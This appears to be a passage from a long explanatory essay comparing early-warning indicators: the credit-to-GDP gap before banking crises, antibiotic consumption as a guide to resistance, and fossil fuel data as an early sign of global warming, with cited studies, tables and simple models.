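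The debt service thresholds are distances above each country's 20-year average. Adding property prices to the debt service ratio for all borrowers nearly halved its noise while catching almost as many crises. Adding them to the credit gap helped less, and the combined rule caught fewer crises. The result for the credit gap alone is based on 30 crises.

### Britain before 1991 and 2007

The 9-point threshold would have warned of both British crises described earlier, which followed similar booms. In the late 1980s, lending and property prices rose together until monetary policy tightened and the property market declined. Smaller banks made losses and could no longer borrow in the money markets, and from mid-1991 the Bank of England had to lend to a few of them. Property prices again rose quickly in the 2000s, but this time lenders sold many mortgages on as securities. When wholesale funding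 dried up in 2007 and 2008, two of Britain's largest banks, LBG and RBS, needed government support.

According to Drehmann, the credit gap was signalling four years or more before each crisis. Before the second crisis, a gap based on total credit clearly showed the boom from the early 2000s, but one based on Drehmann's series for bank lending did not, because so much of the money came through securitisation. Giese and colleagues used a different bank lending series and found that it did rise above its trend, but more gradually.

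Some measures of risk-taking gave no warning. Before 2007, new British mortgages grew relative to borrowers' incomes, but the ratio of mortgages to home values stayed below its long-run average. Easy credit had helped raise home values, so this ratio looked safe even as households took on more debt.

### How often did a crisis follow?

Banking crises occur about once every 20 to 25 years in a typical country, so the three years before a crisis make up 12% to 15% of the time. Dividing the corresponding odds by the credit gap's noise-to-signal ratio of 25.7% gives a 35% to 41% probability that a crisis follows a signal. Aldasoro and colleagues' rule of thumb is higher, about 50%, but they note that it depends heavily on the sample. By either estimate, a crisis is about three or four times as likely as usual after a signal.

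Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues found a similar result in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), which covers 42 countries since 1950. When household credit had grown unusually fast over three years and house prices had also risen quickly, or business credit and share prices had done the same, a crisis began within the next three years in about 40% of cases. The figure was about 7% when neither credit nor prices had grown fast.

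Many of the booms that didn't end in a crisis still did damage. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues, cited by Giese and colleagues, found that only a third of credit booms led to a crisis, but three fifths led to weak economic growth. The German credit gap gave a warning signal around 2000, which the usual scoring treats as a false alarm because no crisis followed. In Drehmann's view, German banks came under enough strain in the following years to have justified building up extra capital and then releasing it.

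Other false alarms result from the three-year window described earlier. The Dutch credit gap signalled from 1998 to 2004, and a crisis came in 2008, too late for any of those signals to count as correct. Yet Dutch banks would have been better prepared if they had built up capital during those years and kept it. The signal stopped because a long boom raises the trend, which narrows the gap even when debt hasn't fallen. An authority that removes protections as soon as the gap closes may therefore do so at a dangerous time.

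### Disputes over the trend

Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl argued in 2011 that regulators couldn't rely on the credit gap in real time. The filter's estimate of the trend in earlier years changes as new data arrive, and Edge and Meisenzahl found that the resulting revisions to the US gap were substantial. A regulator might raise capital requirements because of a gap that later seemed much smaller.

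The revisions are real, but they don't show that the original signals were poor. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis recalculated the gap with a trend that also used data from later years, unavailable to regulators at the time. This version did better only when the crisis was less than a year away, and much worse at the longer horizons that matter for policy. Including the later years of a boom raises the trend for its earlier years, so the gap opens later. Edge and Meisenzahl's objection would be serious if the gap were supposed to measure the true amount of excess debt, but to work as a warning, it only needs to have been high before crises when calculated from the data available at the time.

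Revisions to the underlying statistics are a separate worry. Giese and colleagues compared successive versions of the British data from 2004 onwards and found large changes in the ratio of credit to GDP. The gap changed less because the revisions moved the trend in the same direction as the ratio.

The econometrician James Hamilton criticized the filter more broadly in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (2018), arguing that it creates patterns that aren't in the data. He proposed predicting the current value by regression on values from several years earlier and treating the prediction error as the gap. Drehmann and Yetman agreed with his criticisms but used data on 41 economies and 27 crises to test whether his method gave better warnings.

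The regression predicted crises poorly when estimated separately for each country. During a long boom, it adapted to rapid credit growth, so the growth no longer looked unusual. Using one set of coefficients for all countries fixed this and gave an AUC of 0.80, against 0.77 for the standard gap. With either method, about 30% of readings were wrong. Over ten years, a regulator could expect the regression to be right for one more quarter than the standard gap.

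The standard gap also performs worse in these results than in those of Aldasoro and colleagues, who accept a single signal in three years. Drehmann and Yetman scored every quarter and found the gap above its threshold in 66% of quarters before crises and 29% of normal quarters. That is a noise-to-signal ratio of 44%, compared with 25.7% in the other study. The samples differ, but it is easier to signal once in three years than to keep signalling throughout. The best threshold was lower, at 6 points instead of 9.

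The choice of λ is unsettled too. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that the best λ was much lower than 400,000, which makes the trend adapt faster. A regulator should therefore not attach much importance to a reading just above or below a threshold.

### Few crises and changing banks

Whichever filter researchers choose, they have few crises to test it on. Most countries have had two or fewer since their data began, so researchers have to apply one threshold to countries with very different banking systems. In the emerging economies that Drehmann and Tsatsaronis examined, there were at most ten crises, and the credit gap was barely better than chance at predicting them more than three years ahead. Older data are somewhat reassuring, since Aldasoro and colleagues cite evidence that similar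 measures helped predict crises as far back as the 1870s.

The gap also can warn only of crises that build up through domestic borrowing. Germany's banks got into trouble in 2007 and 2008 mainly through losses in the United States and Ireland, which no measure of borrowing within Germany could have shown.

Aldasoro and colleagues cautioned that stricter rules since the last crisis could have made banks safer without preventing the usual warning signs, so a high credit gap may now be less likely to precede a crisis. Their June 2017 readings provide a small test, because they were made before the outcomes were known. The gap was above 9 points in Canada, China, Hong Kong and Switzerland, and none of the four had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years. If each had independently faced a 50% chance of a crisis, the chance of all four avoiding one would have been one in sixteen. This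 is weak evidence that the old probabilities are now too high, because there are only four cases and the economies affect one another.

Successful policy would produce the same pattern, because high gaps would no longer precede crises if regulators responded to them effectively. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis connect this with the economist Charles Goodhart's argument that an indicator may stop being informative once policymakers use it as a guide.

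### Acting before losses appear

After the 2007 crisis, bank regulators and accountants changed their rules so that banks would prepare for losses earlier. The Basel Committee made the credit gap the common guide for setting the countercyclical capital buffer. Under its formula, the buffer is zero while the gap is below 2 points, then rises evenly to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points. A gap of 6 points therefore gives a buffer of 1.25%. National authorities don't have to follow the formula. The Bank of England, for example, chose to monitor 18 core indicators, including the credit gap.

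A signal that is wrong more than half the time can still justify such a buffer. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite estimates that raising capital requirements by one percentage point lowers GDP by 0.1% to 0.2%, while Drehmann and Yetman put the typical cost of a systemic crisis at 100% of a year's GDP or more. Suppose an authority requires the extra point of capital for five years, at an annual cost of 0.2% of GDP, or 1% in total. With a 35% probability of a crisis, the requirement is worthwhile if it reduces the cost of a crisis by more than about 3%.

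The credit gap is less useful for deciding when to release the buffer. It falls slowly after a crisis begins, and can rise if GDP shrinks faster than debt. Giese and colleagues suggest watching credit growth and lending spreads instead. They add that a jump in banks' borrowing costs may be a reason to delay the release, because investors worried about a bank's solvency may not let it operate with less capital.

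Accounting rules changed in a similar direction. A loan-loss provision is an amount a bank deducts from its profits to cover bad loans. Under the older incurred-loss rules, a bank could make one only when it had evidence, such as missed payments, that a loss had already occurred. Low defaults near the peak of a boom therefore kept provisions low and reported profits high.

The international standard IFRS 9, in force since 2018, requires a provision for expected losses as soon as a bank makes a loan. At first this covers only the losses expected from defaults in the next 12 months. If the borrower's credit risk rises significantly, the provision must cover expected losses over the whole life of the loan. American rules, which large listed banks began to apply in 2020, require the lifetime provision from the start. If a bank expects to lose 10 units each year on a group of three-year loans,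 the provision on the first day, ignoring interest, is zero under the incurred-loss rules, 10 under IFRS 9 and 30 under the American rules.

American provisions rise as banks lend more, while the larger increase under IFRS 9 comes only after borrowers' credit worsens. Both depend on banks' forecasts, which may be too optimistic after several years of low defaults. In 2000, Spain tried to avoid this problem by basing some provisions on average losses over the credit cycle. The reserves helped Spanish banks after 2008, but they were much smaller than the eventual losses.

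### Buffers in normal times

Many European authorities now require a buffer without waiting for a credit signal. By 31 March 2026, 25 countries in the European Economic Area had a positive buffer in force or announced, according to the ESRB's latest annual report. The capital that euro area banks held in these buffers grew by €82.4 billion between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025. According to a law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *EU joint report on use of countercyclical capital buffer* (2025), authorities in most countries don't expect this policy to raise requirements at the peak of a boom. Banks just have to build up part of the capital earlier.

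The practice has spread beyond Europe, but the buffers are often small. In a 2025 survey of 22 central banks, the average buffer for normal conditions was 0.6% and the median was 0.3% (Central Banking, *Neutral counter-cyclical capital buffer averages less than 1%*).

Some countries are still responding to rapid lending. Bulgaria announced that it will raise its capital buffer requirement for banks to 2.25%, partly because credit growth has stayed strong. Croatia will raise its requirement to the same level in October 2027, according to the ECB's *Macroprudential measures*.

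On the credit gap alone, most large economies would need no buffer. Funcas lists these gaps for the end of 2025, calculated from BIS data:

| Economy | Credit-to-GDP gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Spain | −26.8 |
| Euro area | −18.4 |
| United Kingdom | −17.8 |
| France | −15.1 |
| United States | −11.5 |
| South Korea | −8.0 |
| China | −7.7 |
| Mexico | −3.0 |
| Brazil | 1.8 |
| Japan | 6.8 |

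Only Japan's gap was above the 2-point level at which the Basel guide suggests starting a buffer, and no country's was above 9. But a negative gap doesn't mean the risk is low. Spain's boom before 2008 raised its trend so far that the gap was still −50.7 in June 2017, after years of borrowers paying down debt. Lending could then grow quickly for a long time before the gap became positive. The Bank of Spain considers the BIS measure inadequate on its own, and its preferred version was only −2.4 at the last reading. China's gap fell from 16.7 in June 2017 to −7.7, but Funcas advises caution because of the debt the country has accumulated over the past decade.

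Spain is raising its buffer to 1% in October 2026 even though its credit gap is negative. The Bank of England kept its buffer at 2% in November 2026 to leave banks room to absorb unexpected shocks, according to Yicai's *英国央行：将逆周期缓冲资本率维持在2%不变* (2026). Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned at the same time that risks from energy, government debt and the financing of AI could hit together. The credit gap excludes government debt, and it would show heavy borrowing by one industry only if that borrowing were large relative to the whole economy.

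## Does antibiotic consumption predict resistant infections?

Antibiotic consumption predicts fairly well which countries will have a lot of resistance, but it is a poor guide to when resistance will rise. Credit growth worked as a warning because it surged in the years before many banking crises. Antibiotic consumption changes more slowly, and countries that use a lot of antibiotics one year usually use a lot the next. Many types of resistance in Europe have either stayed level for years or risen and then levelled off.

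### Selection and transmission

When someone takes an antibiotic, susceptible bacteria die and resistant ones have more room to multiply, a process called selection. *E. coli* and several other dangerous species often live in people without causing disease, so antibiotics taken for any reason act on them too (Emons, Blanquart and Lehtinen, 2025, *The evolution of antibiotic resistance in Europe, 1998–2019*). One drug can also favour resistance to another, because bacteria often carry several resistance genes together.

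People then pass resistant bacteria to others, including those who have taken no antibiotics. The number of resistant infections therefore depends on both selection and how easily the bacteria spread, but consumption data measure only selection pressure.

In the simplest model, the odds that a bacterium is resistant grow at a constant rate:

f(t) / (1 − f(t)) = [f(0) / (1 − f(0))] × e^((u − c) × t)

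Here f is the resistant share of the bacteria, t is time in years, u is the number of antibiotic courses per person per year, and c is the disadvantage that resistant bacteria have when no antibiotic is present. If people take one course every two years and c is 0.05, the resistant share rises from 1% to 50% in about 10 years. Higher consumption makes it rise faster. Whenever u is larger than c, the model predicts that resistance will eventually reach 100%, but this has rarely happened.

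### Daily doses and resistant shares

The usual unit of antibiotic consumption is the defined daily dose, which the World Health Organization (WHO) sets for each drug based on what an adult typically takes in a day. Researchers convert sales or prescriptions into these doses and divide by population. Giske, Diaz Högberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030* that EU consumption in 2025 was 18.9 doses per 1,000 people per day. That is roughly equivalent to 1.9% of the population taking an antibiotic on any given day.

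Total consumption counts every dose equally, regardless of the drug or whether the patient needed it. But resistance follows the use of some drugs much sooner than that of others. *Analysis of European Surveillance of Antimicrobial Consumption/European Antimicrobial Resistance Surveillance Network Data* (2025) reports that *Streptococcus pyogenes*, which causes many throat infections, is only now showing the first signs of resistance after about 80 years of penicillin use. In contrast, hospitals had outbreaks of resistant bacteria soon after they began using third-generation cephalosporins, which act against a wider range of bacteria.

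Laboratories measure resistance by growing bacteria from patients' samples and testing them against antibiotics. The resistant share is the percentage of tested bacterial samples, called isolates, that resist a particular drug. This share doesn't show how many people are ill. If a country goes from 20 resistant infections out of 100 to 40 out of 200, the share is still 20%, although twice as many people have a resistant infection. The EU's official targets use the number of resistant bloodstream infections per 100,000 people, which would show the increase.

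### Comparisons between countries

*Outpatient antibiotic use in Europe and association with resistance* (Goossens et al., 2005) compared outpatient consumption across Europe, using data for 1997 to 2002 from a network of 32 countries. France used the most, at 32.2 daily doses per 1,000 people, and the Netherlands the least, at 10.0. Consumption was generally low in the north, moderate in the east and high in the south, and it was correlated with resistance.

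A larger joint analysis, *Antimicrobial Drug Use and Resistance in Europe* (van de Sande-Bruinsma, Grundmann and colleagues, 2008), combined data on outpatient consumption from 2000 to 2004 with data on resistance in bloodstream infections from 2002 to 2005. The regressions covered the 17 countries with complete data and weighted them equally. The table shows which group of drugs best predicted each type of resistance and how much of the variation between countries it explained. Pneumococci are bacteria that commonly cause pneumonia.

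| Type of resistance | Best predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumococci resistant to penicillin | Use of penicillins | 61% |
| Pneumococci resistant to erythromycin | Use of cephalosporins and related drugs | 48% |
| *E. coli* resistant to fluoroquinolones | Use of fluoroquinolones | 36% |

The second result is odd because erythromycin is a macrolide, not a cephalosporin. Countries that used a lot of cephalosporins also used a lot of macrolides, and many of their pneumococci resisted both penicillin and erythromycin, so it's hard to separate the effects of the drugs by comparing countries.

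The study also could not measure the delay between consumption and resistance. Van de Sande-Bruinsma and colleagues tried 11 combinations of consumption and resistance years, including same-year data and delays of one and two years, and found no significant difference between them. Consumption two years earlier predicted resistance about as well as current consumption did because the countries stayed in much the same order throughout, so the result doesn't show that consumption gives two years' warning.

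The 2025 analysis covered 29 countries and 14 types of resistance. Total antibiotic consumption was correlated with all 14, with coefficients from 0.39 to 0.67. Only seven of these associations remained significant in models that also included the use of individual drug groups.

### How soon does resistance follow use?

Hospital data are better suited to measuring the delay, because hospitals often record consumption and resistance every month. *Systematic review of time lag between antibiotic use and rise of resistant pathogens* (Poku, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) covers 29 studies of adults in hospital, nearly all in Europe. Twenty-eight were ecological, meaning they compared totals for a ward or hospital instead of following individual patients. Most found lags of 0 to 6 months.

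These figures are less precise than they look. A typical study calculated the correlation at several lags and reported the strongest, usually without a measure of uncertainty. When the correlations are noisy, chance can influence which lag appears strongest. Most studies also reported a lag only where they found a significant association, so the review provides little evidence about cases in which consumption changed and resistance didn't follow.

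However, studies of individual patients support a short delay. Poku and colleagues describe an earlier review of 25 such studies, which found that resistance increased immediately after treatment and generally lasted one to three months. In another review, resistance appeared within a month and faded over the following 3 to 12 months. The only one of the 29 studies that used individual-level data suggests that some effects last longer. Patients who had taken fluoroquinolones 12 to 24 months earlier were still more likely to carry a type of resistant gut bacteria.

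A hospital that checks its own prescribing every month might be able to use a warning of up to six months. National statistics are published too late for that. The EU's consumption figures for 2025 came out in November 2026, at least ten months after the last prescriptions they covered.

### Rising, then levelling off

In the simple model, continued consumption pushes resistance towards 100%, so every year of heavy use would warn of more resistance to come. Emons and colleagues tested this prediction with more than 3.3 million isolates collected in 30 European countries between 1998 and 2019. They followed 887 combinations of a bacterium, a drug and a country, such as *E. coli* and ciprofloxacin in one country.

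For each combination, they fitted three curves to the resistant share. One was a flat line, and another was the S-shaped curve of the simple model, which rises to 100% or falls to zero. The third was an S-shaped curve that levels off at a plateau, K:

f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−s × (t − m)))

Here s controls how quickly the share rises, and m is the year it reaches half of K. The analysis used the curve that fitted best after a penalty for extra parameters, and left out the 10% of combinations that no curve fitted well.

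A flat line best described 37% of the remaining combinations, and a rise to a plateau best described 21%. Another 20% were increasing without a visible plateau, and 21% were decreasing. The choice of curves matters. When Emons and colleagues used only the simple model, 61% of all combinations seemed to be rising, but a flat line or a plateau described two thirds of those better. Even the rising combinations rose slowly under the simple model. At the median rate, resistance would take 165 years to go from 1% to 99%.

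Biologists don't agree on why resistance levels off. One possibility is that resistant strains do well in groups of people who take many antibiotics and badly in groups who take few, so neither resistant nor susceptible strains displace the other. Whatever the mechanism, resistance stops growing while consumption continues, much as in the stock model when losses catch up with additions.

Emons and colleagues then compared consumption with three features of these curves. The table gives average rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put countries or years in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

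| Feature of resistance | Community consumption | Hospital consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the plateau, across countries | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Fastest rate of increase, across countries | 0.18 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Changes from year to year within a country | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.10 |

In countries that consumed more antibiotics, resistance tended to plateau at a higher level and, less clearly, to reach that plateau faster. Within a country, resistance followed changes in hospital consumption only weakly and did not follow changes in community consumption. Consumption varied little from year to year compared with its overall level, so the data provide little evidence about the effect of a large change, such as a doubling.

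The plateau is a serious problem for anyone using consumption to monitor resistance. Suppose an authority sets an alarm at 20 daily doses per 1,000 people. In a country that always uses 25, the alarm is on before resistance appears, while resistance rises, and for decades after it levels off. If the alarm is meant to predict an increase in resistance, it is wrong in most of those years. An alarm based on the latest change in consumption would do little better than chance, given correlations of 0.10 or less.

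Antibiotic consumption is more useful for deciding where to put permanent protections, such as strict prescribing rules and more infection-control staff, than as a warning. It is probably most informative as a warning when a drug is new to a country, because resistance is then still far below its plateau. Even then, consumption correlates only weakly with how fast resistance rises.

Emons and colleagues caution that bacteria may evolve forms of resistance that reduce their fitness less, which would raise the plateau, and that their results may not hold outside Europe. Changes in which hospitals report, or in how laboratories define resistance, could have produced some of the trends.

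### Sanitation, temperature and travel

Much of the variation in resistance between countries must come from something other than antibiotic consumption. In *Determinants of Antimicrobial Resistance among the Different European Countries*, Silva, Nogueira and Paiva (2021) compared resistance in hospital-acquired infections with outpatient consumption in 20 countries. The correlation was 0.34, too low to distinguish from chance with that number of countries. Resistance was lower in countries that spent more on health per person. When they adjusted for this spending, consumption became a clear predictor of resistance, and consumption and spending together explained 74% of the variation.

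Silva and colleagues suspect that spending is a proxy for better hygiene, more nurses per patient and therefore less transmission. They cite a worldwide study by Peter Collignon and others in which antibiotic consumption was only weakly related to resistance, while better infrastructure, such as access to electricity, was strongly associated with less resistance. Researchers have also linked resistance to quality of government. According to Geddes (2025), in *Common bacterial infections becoming increasingly untreatable, WHO warns*, WHO's latest global report shows that resistance was rising fastest where health systems were weakest.

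Temperature may also matter, since bacteria multiply and exchange genes faster when it is warm. McGough, MacFadden and colleagues (2020), in *Rates of increase of antibiotic resistance and ambient temperature in Europe*, studied 28 countries from 2000 to 2016. For *E. coli* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a gut bacterium that causes severe infections in hospitals, the resistant share rose faster in warmer countries. Each 10°C difference was associated with an extra 0.33 to 1.2 percentage points a year, even after adjustment for antibiotic consumption and population density. The association was reversed for methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA), which makes a direct effect of heat less plausible. Southern Europe also differs from the north in many ways besides temperature.

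Travellers also bring resistant bacteria home. The 2025 analysis of 29 countries describes studies in which visitors to tropical regions picked up resistant gut bacteria, and the risk was higher for those who took certain antibiotics on the trip. Movement between countries weakens the correlation between antibiotic consumption and resistance, because a country where doctors prescribe carefully still receives bacteria from countries where they don't.

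All these comparisons use country-level data, so they can't show whether the people who took the antibiotics, or those they infected, were the ones with resistant infections. Resistance can also affect consumption, because doctors who often see resistance to one drug prescribe more of another. The samples are small too, at 17 or 29 countries, and extra years of data add little because a country's figures barely change from one year to the next. These limits cast little doubt on selection itself, which the studies of individual patients show directly, but they leave it uncertain how much of the difference between countries selection explains.

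### When consumption falls

In the simple model, resistance is much easier to gain than to lose. With the numbers used earlier, the resistant share took about 10 years to rise from 1% to 50%. If everyone then stopped taking the drug, only the cost of resistance would bring the share down, and it would take about 92 years to return to 1%. Halving consumption wouldn't reverse the rise, because u would still be larger than c.

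Actual declines in antibiotic use have also often reduced resistance less than hoped. Van de Sande-Bruinsma and colleagues report that penicillin use fell steadily in the Czech Republic, France, Germany and Slovakia without a matching fall in penicillin resistance. British doctors largely stopped prescribing co-trimoxazole, yet resistance to it had not declined ten years later, apparently because other antibiotics kept selecting for bacteria that carried the resistance genes. In Spain, by contrast, the share of pneumococci resistant to penicillin fell from 37% to 25% between 2001 and 2005 with no apparent drop in penicillin use.

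Slower growth in resistance is a more realistic hope. Peñalva, Diaz Högberg and colleagues (2019), in *Decreasing and stabilising trends of antimicrobial consumption and resistance in Escherichia coli*, looked for turning points in European data from 2001 to 2018. In almost all cases, consumption stopped growing before resistance did, or in the same year. For instance, hospital use of third-generation cephalosporins grew by 9% a year until 2010 and then levelled off. Resistance to them in *E. coli* grew by 12% a year until 2012 and then by 2% a year.

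The turning points are too uncertain to establish the apparent two-year lead time between cephalosporin use and resistance. The confidence interval for the change in use runs from 2003 to 2015, so use may have changed well after resistance did. For carbapenems, powerful antibiotics that doctors mostly keep for severe infections, consumption and resistance both turned in 2013.

The newest European figures show consumption and resistance moving in opposite directions. Giske and colleagues report these changes:

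| EU measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily doses per 1,000 people | 20.3 | 18.9 | −5.0% |
| MRSA bloodstream infections per 100,000 people | 4.50 | 4.56 | −19.0% |
| Cephalosporin-resistant *E. coli* bloodstream infections per 100,000 people | 11.08 | 12.13 | +16.4% |
| Carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* bloodstream infections per 100,000 people | 3.50 | 3.75 | +72.0% |

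Consumption fell by 6.9% in 2025, while all three kinds of resistant infection became more common. One year is too short to show that the reduction didn't help, and more blood testing or an older population could also have raised the number of infections. Over six years, which is a better test, total consumption hardly changed, while MRSA infections fell by a fifth and carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* infections rose by nearly three quarters, so the total couldn't have predicted both.

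Part of the explanation is that total consumption doesn't show which drugs people take. Hospitals have been relying more on broad-spectrum antibiotics and on "Reserve" antibiotics, which WHO sets aside for infections that resist several drugs. Transmission is another part, and lower consumption alone won't stop it. Genetic studies show carbapenem-resistant strains spreading within hospitals, between them and across borders.

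The EU nevertheless wants to cut consumption by 20% between 2019 and 2030, with recommended national cuts of 3% to 27%, according to *Mapping nationally adopted targets for antimicrobial consumption and stewardship indicators*. This is a sensible target for a driver of resistance that governments can influence, but progress towards it isn't good evidence that resistant infections are falling.

### Resistance as a warning of deaths

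Resistant infections are an outcome of antibiotic use, but they also cause further harm. A patient whose first antibiotic fails loses time before an effective one starts. Once enough infections are resistant, doctors have to change the standard treatment for everyone, which increases selection for resistance to the replacement. This change can be necessary even while the old treatment still works for most infections. The United States stopped recommending ciprofloxacin and related drugs for gonorrhoea in 2007, when less than 15% of cases were resistant to ciprofloxacin.

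The resistant share can therefore give a useful warning if someone notices it early. Suppose resistance starts at 1%, eventually levels off at 40%, and rises by 3.9 percentage points a year at its fastest, the average that Emons and colleagues found for resistance that later levelled off. It would reach 4% after four years, 15% after eight and 29% after twelve, and consumption could stay the same throughout. An authority that acted at 5% would have nearly four years before the share reached 15%.

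Estimates of deaths become available much later than infection data. When Giske and colleagues published infection rates for 2025, the death toll they cited, more than 35,000 in the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area, was for 2020. Silva and colleagues cite estimates that deaths from carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* in Europe increased sixfold between 2007 and 2015. Peñalva and colleagues report that the resistant share grew by about 35% a year from 2006 to 2013, an eightfold increase in total. The two increases aren't independent evidence, because researchers estimate deaths partly from the number of resistant infections.

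The further resistance has spread in a country, the less warning the country can still get. In ten of the 43 countries that sent data to WHO's European office, at least half of *K. pneumoniae* isolates were resistant to carbapenems, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *ВОЗ выразила беспокойство из-за роста заражений супербактерией в ЕС* (2026). Most of the ten are in the south and east of the region. In other countries the share is still below 1%, so a few extra resistant infections could prompt screening and isolation of patients before resistant bacteria become common.

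## What did fossil fuel data show before temperature did?

Fuel data and some basic physics were enough to predict global warming decades before anyone could identify a human influence in the temperature record. A British engineer made the calculation in 1938, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, did not conclude until 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence. Past fuel use is a good guide to later warming because carbon dioxide (CO2) keeps building up for as long as people emit more than the oceans and land absorb. Antibiotic resistance, however, often levels off while consumption continues, which made consumption a poor warning.

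### From fuel to temperature

Burning a tonne of carbon produces 3.67 tonnes of CO2, because each carbon atom combines with two oxygen atoms. A tonne of coal that is 70% carbon therefore produces about 2.6 tonnes. Researchers can estimate emissions this way from ordinary records of coal, oil and gas use.

Only part of the CO2 that people emit stays in the air. According to *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, people emitted 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025 through fossil fuels, cement and changes in land use such as deforestation. About 16 billion tonnes stayed in the air, while the oceans took up 12 billion and the land 13 billion. The estimates leave about 2 billion tonnes unexplained.

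CO2 in the air absorbs some of the heat that the Earth would otherwise radiate to space. The size of this effect, called radiative forcing, depends roughly on the logarithm of the concentration:

F = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

F is in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, C is the concentration now, and C₀ is the concentration in 1750, 278 parts per million (ppm). In 2025 the concentration was 425.6 ppm, so the formula gives 2.3 watts. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed method and gives 2.37. Other greenhouse gases add to this and air pollution reduces it, for a total of 3.10.

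Forcing makes the Earth take in more energy than it gives off. The difference is called the Earth's energy imbalance, and about 91% of the extra heat goes into the ocean. As the surface warms, it radiates more heat, which would eventually end the imbalance if the forcing stopped growing.

| Place in the chain | Measure | Recent value |
|---|---|---|
| Input | CO2 emissions | 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025 |
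| Stock | CO2 concentration | 425.6 ppm in 2025 |
| Heat retained | Earth's energy imbalance | 1.12 watts per square metre, 2013–2025 average |
| Outcome | Human-caused warming since 1850–1900 | 1.37°C in 2025 |

### Callendar's calculation

The engineer Guy Callendar estimated in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938) that burning fuel had added about 150 billion tons of CO2 to the air in half a century, and that three quarters of it was still there. He used the way CO2 absorbs radiation to calculate that the added CO2 was warming the world by 0.003°C a year.

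Callendar's data were good for the time. The World Economic Forum's *The Callendar effect* (2022) reports that he put annual emissions at about 4.3 billion tons, compared with a modern estimate of 4.2 billion for the same year. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, note that his figures for CO2 concentration around 1900 and 1935 were very close to later measurements of old air trapped in ice.

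He estimated that three quarters of emitted CO2 stays in the air, but the actual share is about half. Archer and Pierrehumbert attribute the error to his underestimating emissions somewhat. Fuel data also left out CO2 from deforestation and other changes in land use, which were a larger source of human emissions than fossil fuels until around 1950, as Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Global Carbon Budget 2025*.

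Callendar's more serious mistake was to assume that emissions would stay constant. At the 0.003°C a year he calculated, the world would warm by 0.3°C in a century, and he thought a little warming would do no harm. Fossil emissions are now about nine times what they were in 1938, and human-caused warming is also about nine times as fast as he calculated, at 0.027°C a year. The match is partly a coincidence, because today's rate also reflects other gases and cleaner air. Still, it shows why a warning based on an input has to include a forecast of how fast the input will grow.

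Callendar's fuel calculation was much sounder than the temperature evidence he offered for it. He thought he could already see the warming. Records from 200 weather stations showed a rise of 0.005°C a year, according to ASME's *The Engineer Who Discovered Global Warming*, not far from the 0.003°C he had calculated. Archer and Pierrehumbert say he was mistaken, because scientists now think the human influence didn't exceed natural variability until the 1970s. Around 1940, temperatures seemed to start falling, which EBSCO's *Callendar Connects Industry with Increased Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* lists among the reasons his work didn't win wide acceptance, along with a belief that the oceans would absorb the extra CO2.

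### Keeling's measurements and the 1981 forecast

Measurements of the air could show whether the oceans were absorbing all the CO2. In 1958 Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began regular measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and at the South Pole, far from most local sources of CO2. The concentration rose from year to year by more than it fluctuated, so the increase was clear within a few years. Keeling's data confirmed that much of the CO2 from fuel was staying in the air, but did not show how much warming it would cause.

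Two decades later, in 1981, James Hansen and six colleagues at NASA wrote that the major difficulty in accepting the theory that CO2 warms the climate was the absence of warming to match the rise in CO2. By the estimates they cited, the Northern Hemisphere had cooled by about 0.5°C between 1940 and 1970, while CO2 was building up rapidly.

Hansen, Johnson and colleagues' *Climate impact of increasing atmospheric carbon dioxide* (1981) forecast that warming was very likely in the 1980s and would emerge from natural variability by the end of the century. They expected it to exceed one standard deviation of the natural variation in the 1980s and two in the 1990s. They based this forecast on a model in which doubling CO2 eventually warms the surface by 2.8°C, a figure they thought could be wrong by a factor of two.

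The IPCC reached its 1995 conclusion at about the time expected from NASA's forecast. The conclusion relied partly on patterns, such as where in the atmosphere temperatures had changed, that fitted human causes better than natural ones. It came 57 years after Callendar's calculation, 37 years after Keeling's first measurements and 14 years after the NASA forecast.

### Why temperature was late

The ocean takes a long time to warm. Hansen and colleagues calculated that the CO2 increase from 1880 to 1980 would have warmed the surface by 0.5°C if the ocean stored no heat. Including the top 100 metres, which mix quickly, reduced the figure to 0.4°C, and letting heat spread into deeper water reduced it to 0.25°C. Half the expected warming had therefore not yet appeared in the surface record, and the full effect could take several more decades to appear.

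Air pollution hid some of the remaining warming. Burning coal and oil releases sulphur, which forms tiny airborne particles called aerosols. These cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and making clouds brighter. They fall out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, while CO2 accumulates. When fuel use grows quickly, as it did after 1945, the cooling from the added pollution begins almost at once, but most of the warming from the added CO2 comes later.

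Hansen and colleagues suspected that human-made aerosols had no major effect, because bright sulphate cools the planet and dark soot warms it. Forster and colleagues now estimate that aerosols offset about 1 watt per square metre of the 3.6 watts from long-lived greenhouse gases, with a wide range for aerosols of 0.4 to 1.6 watts.

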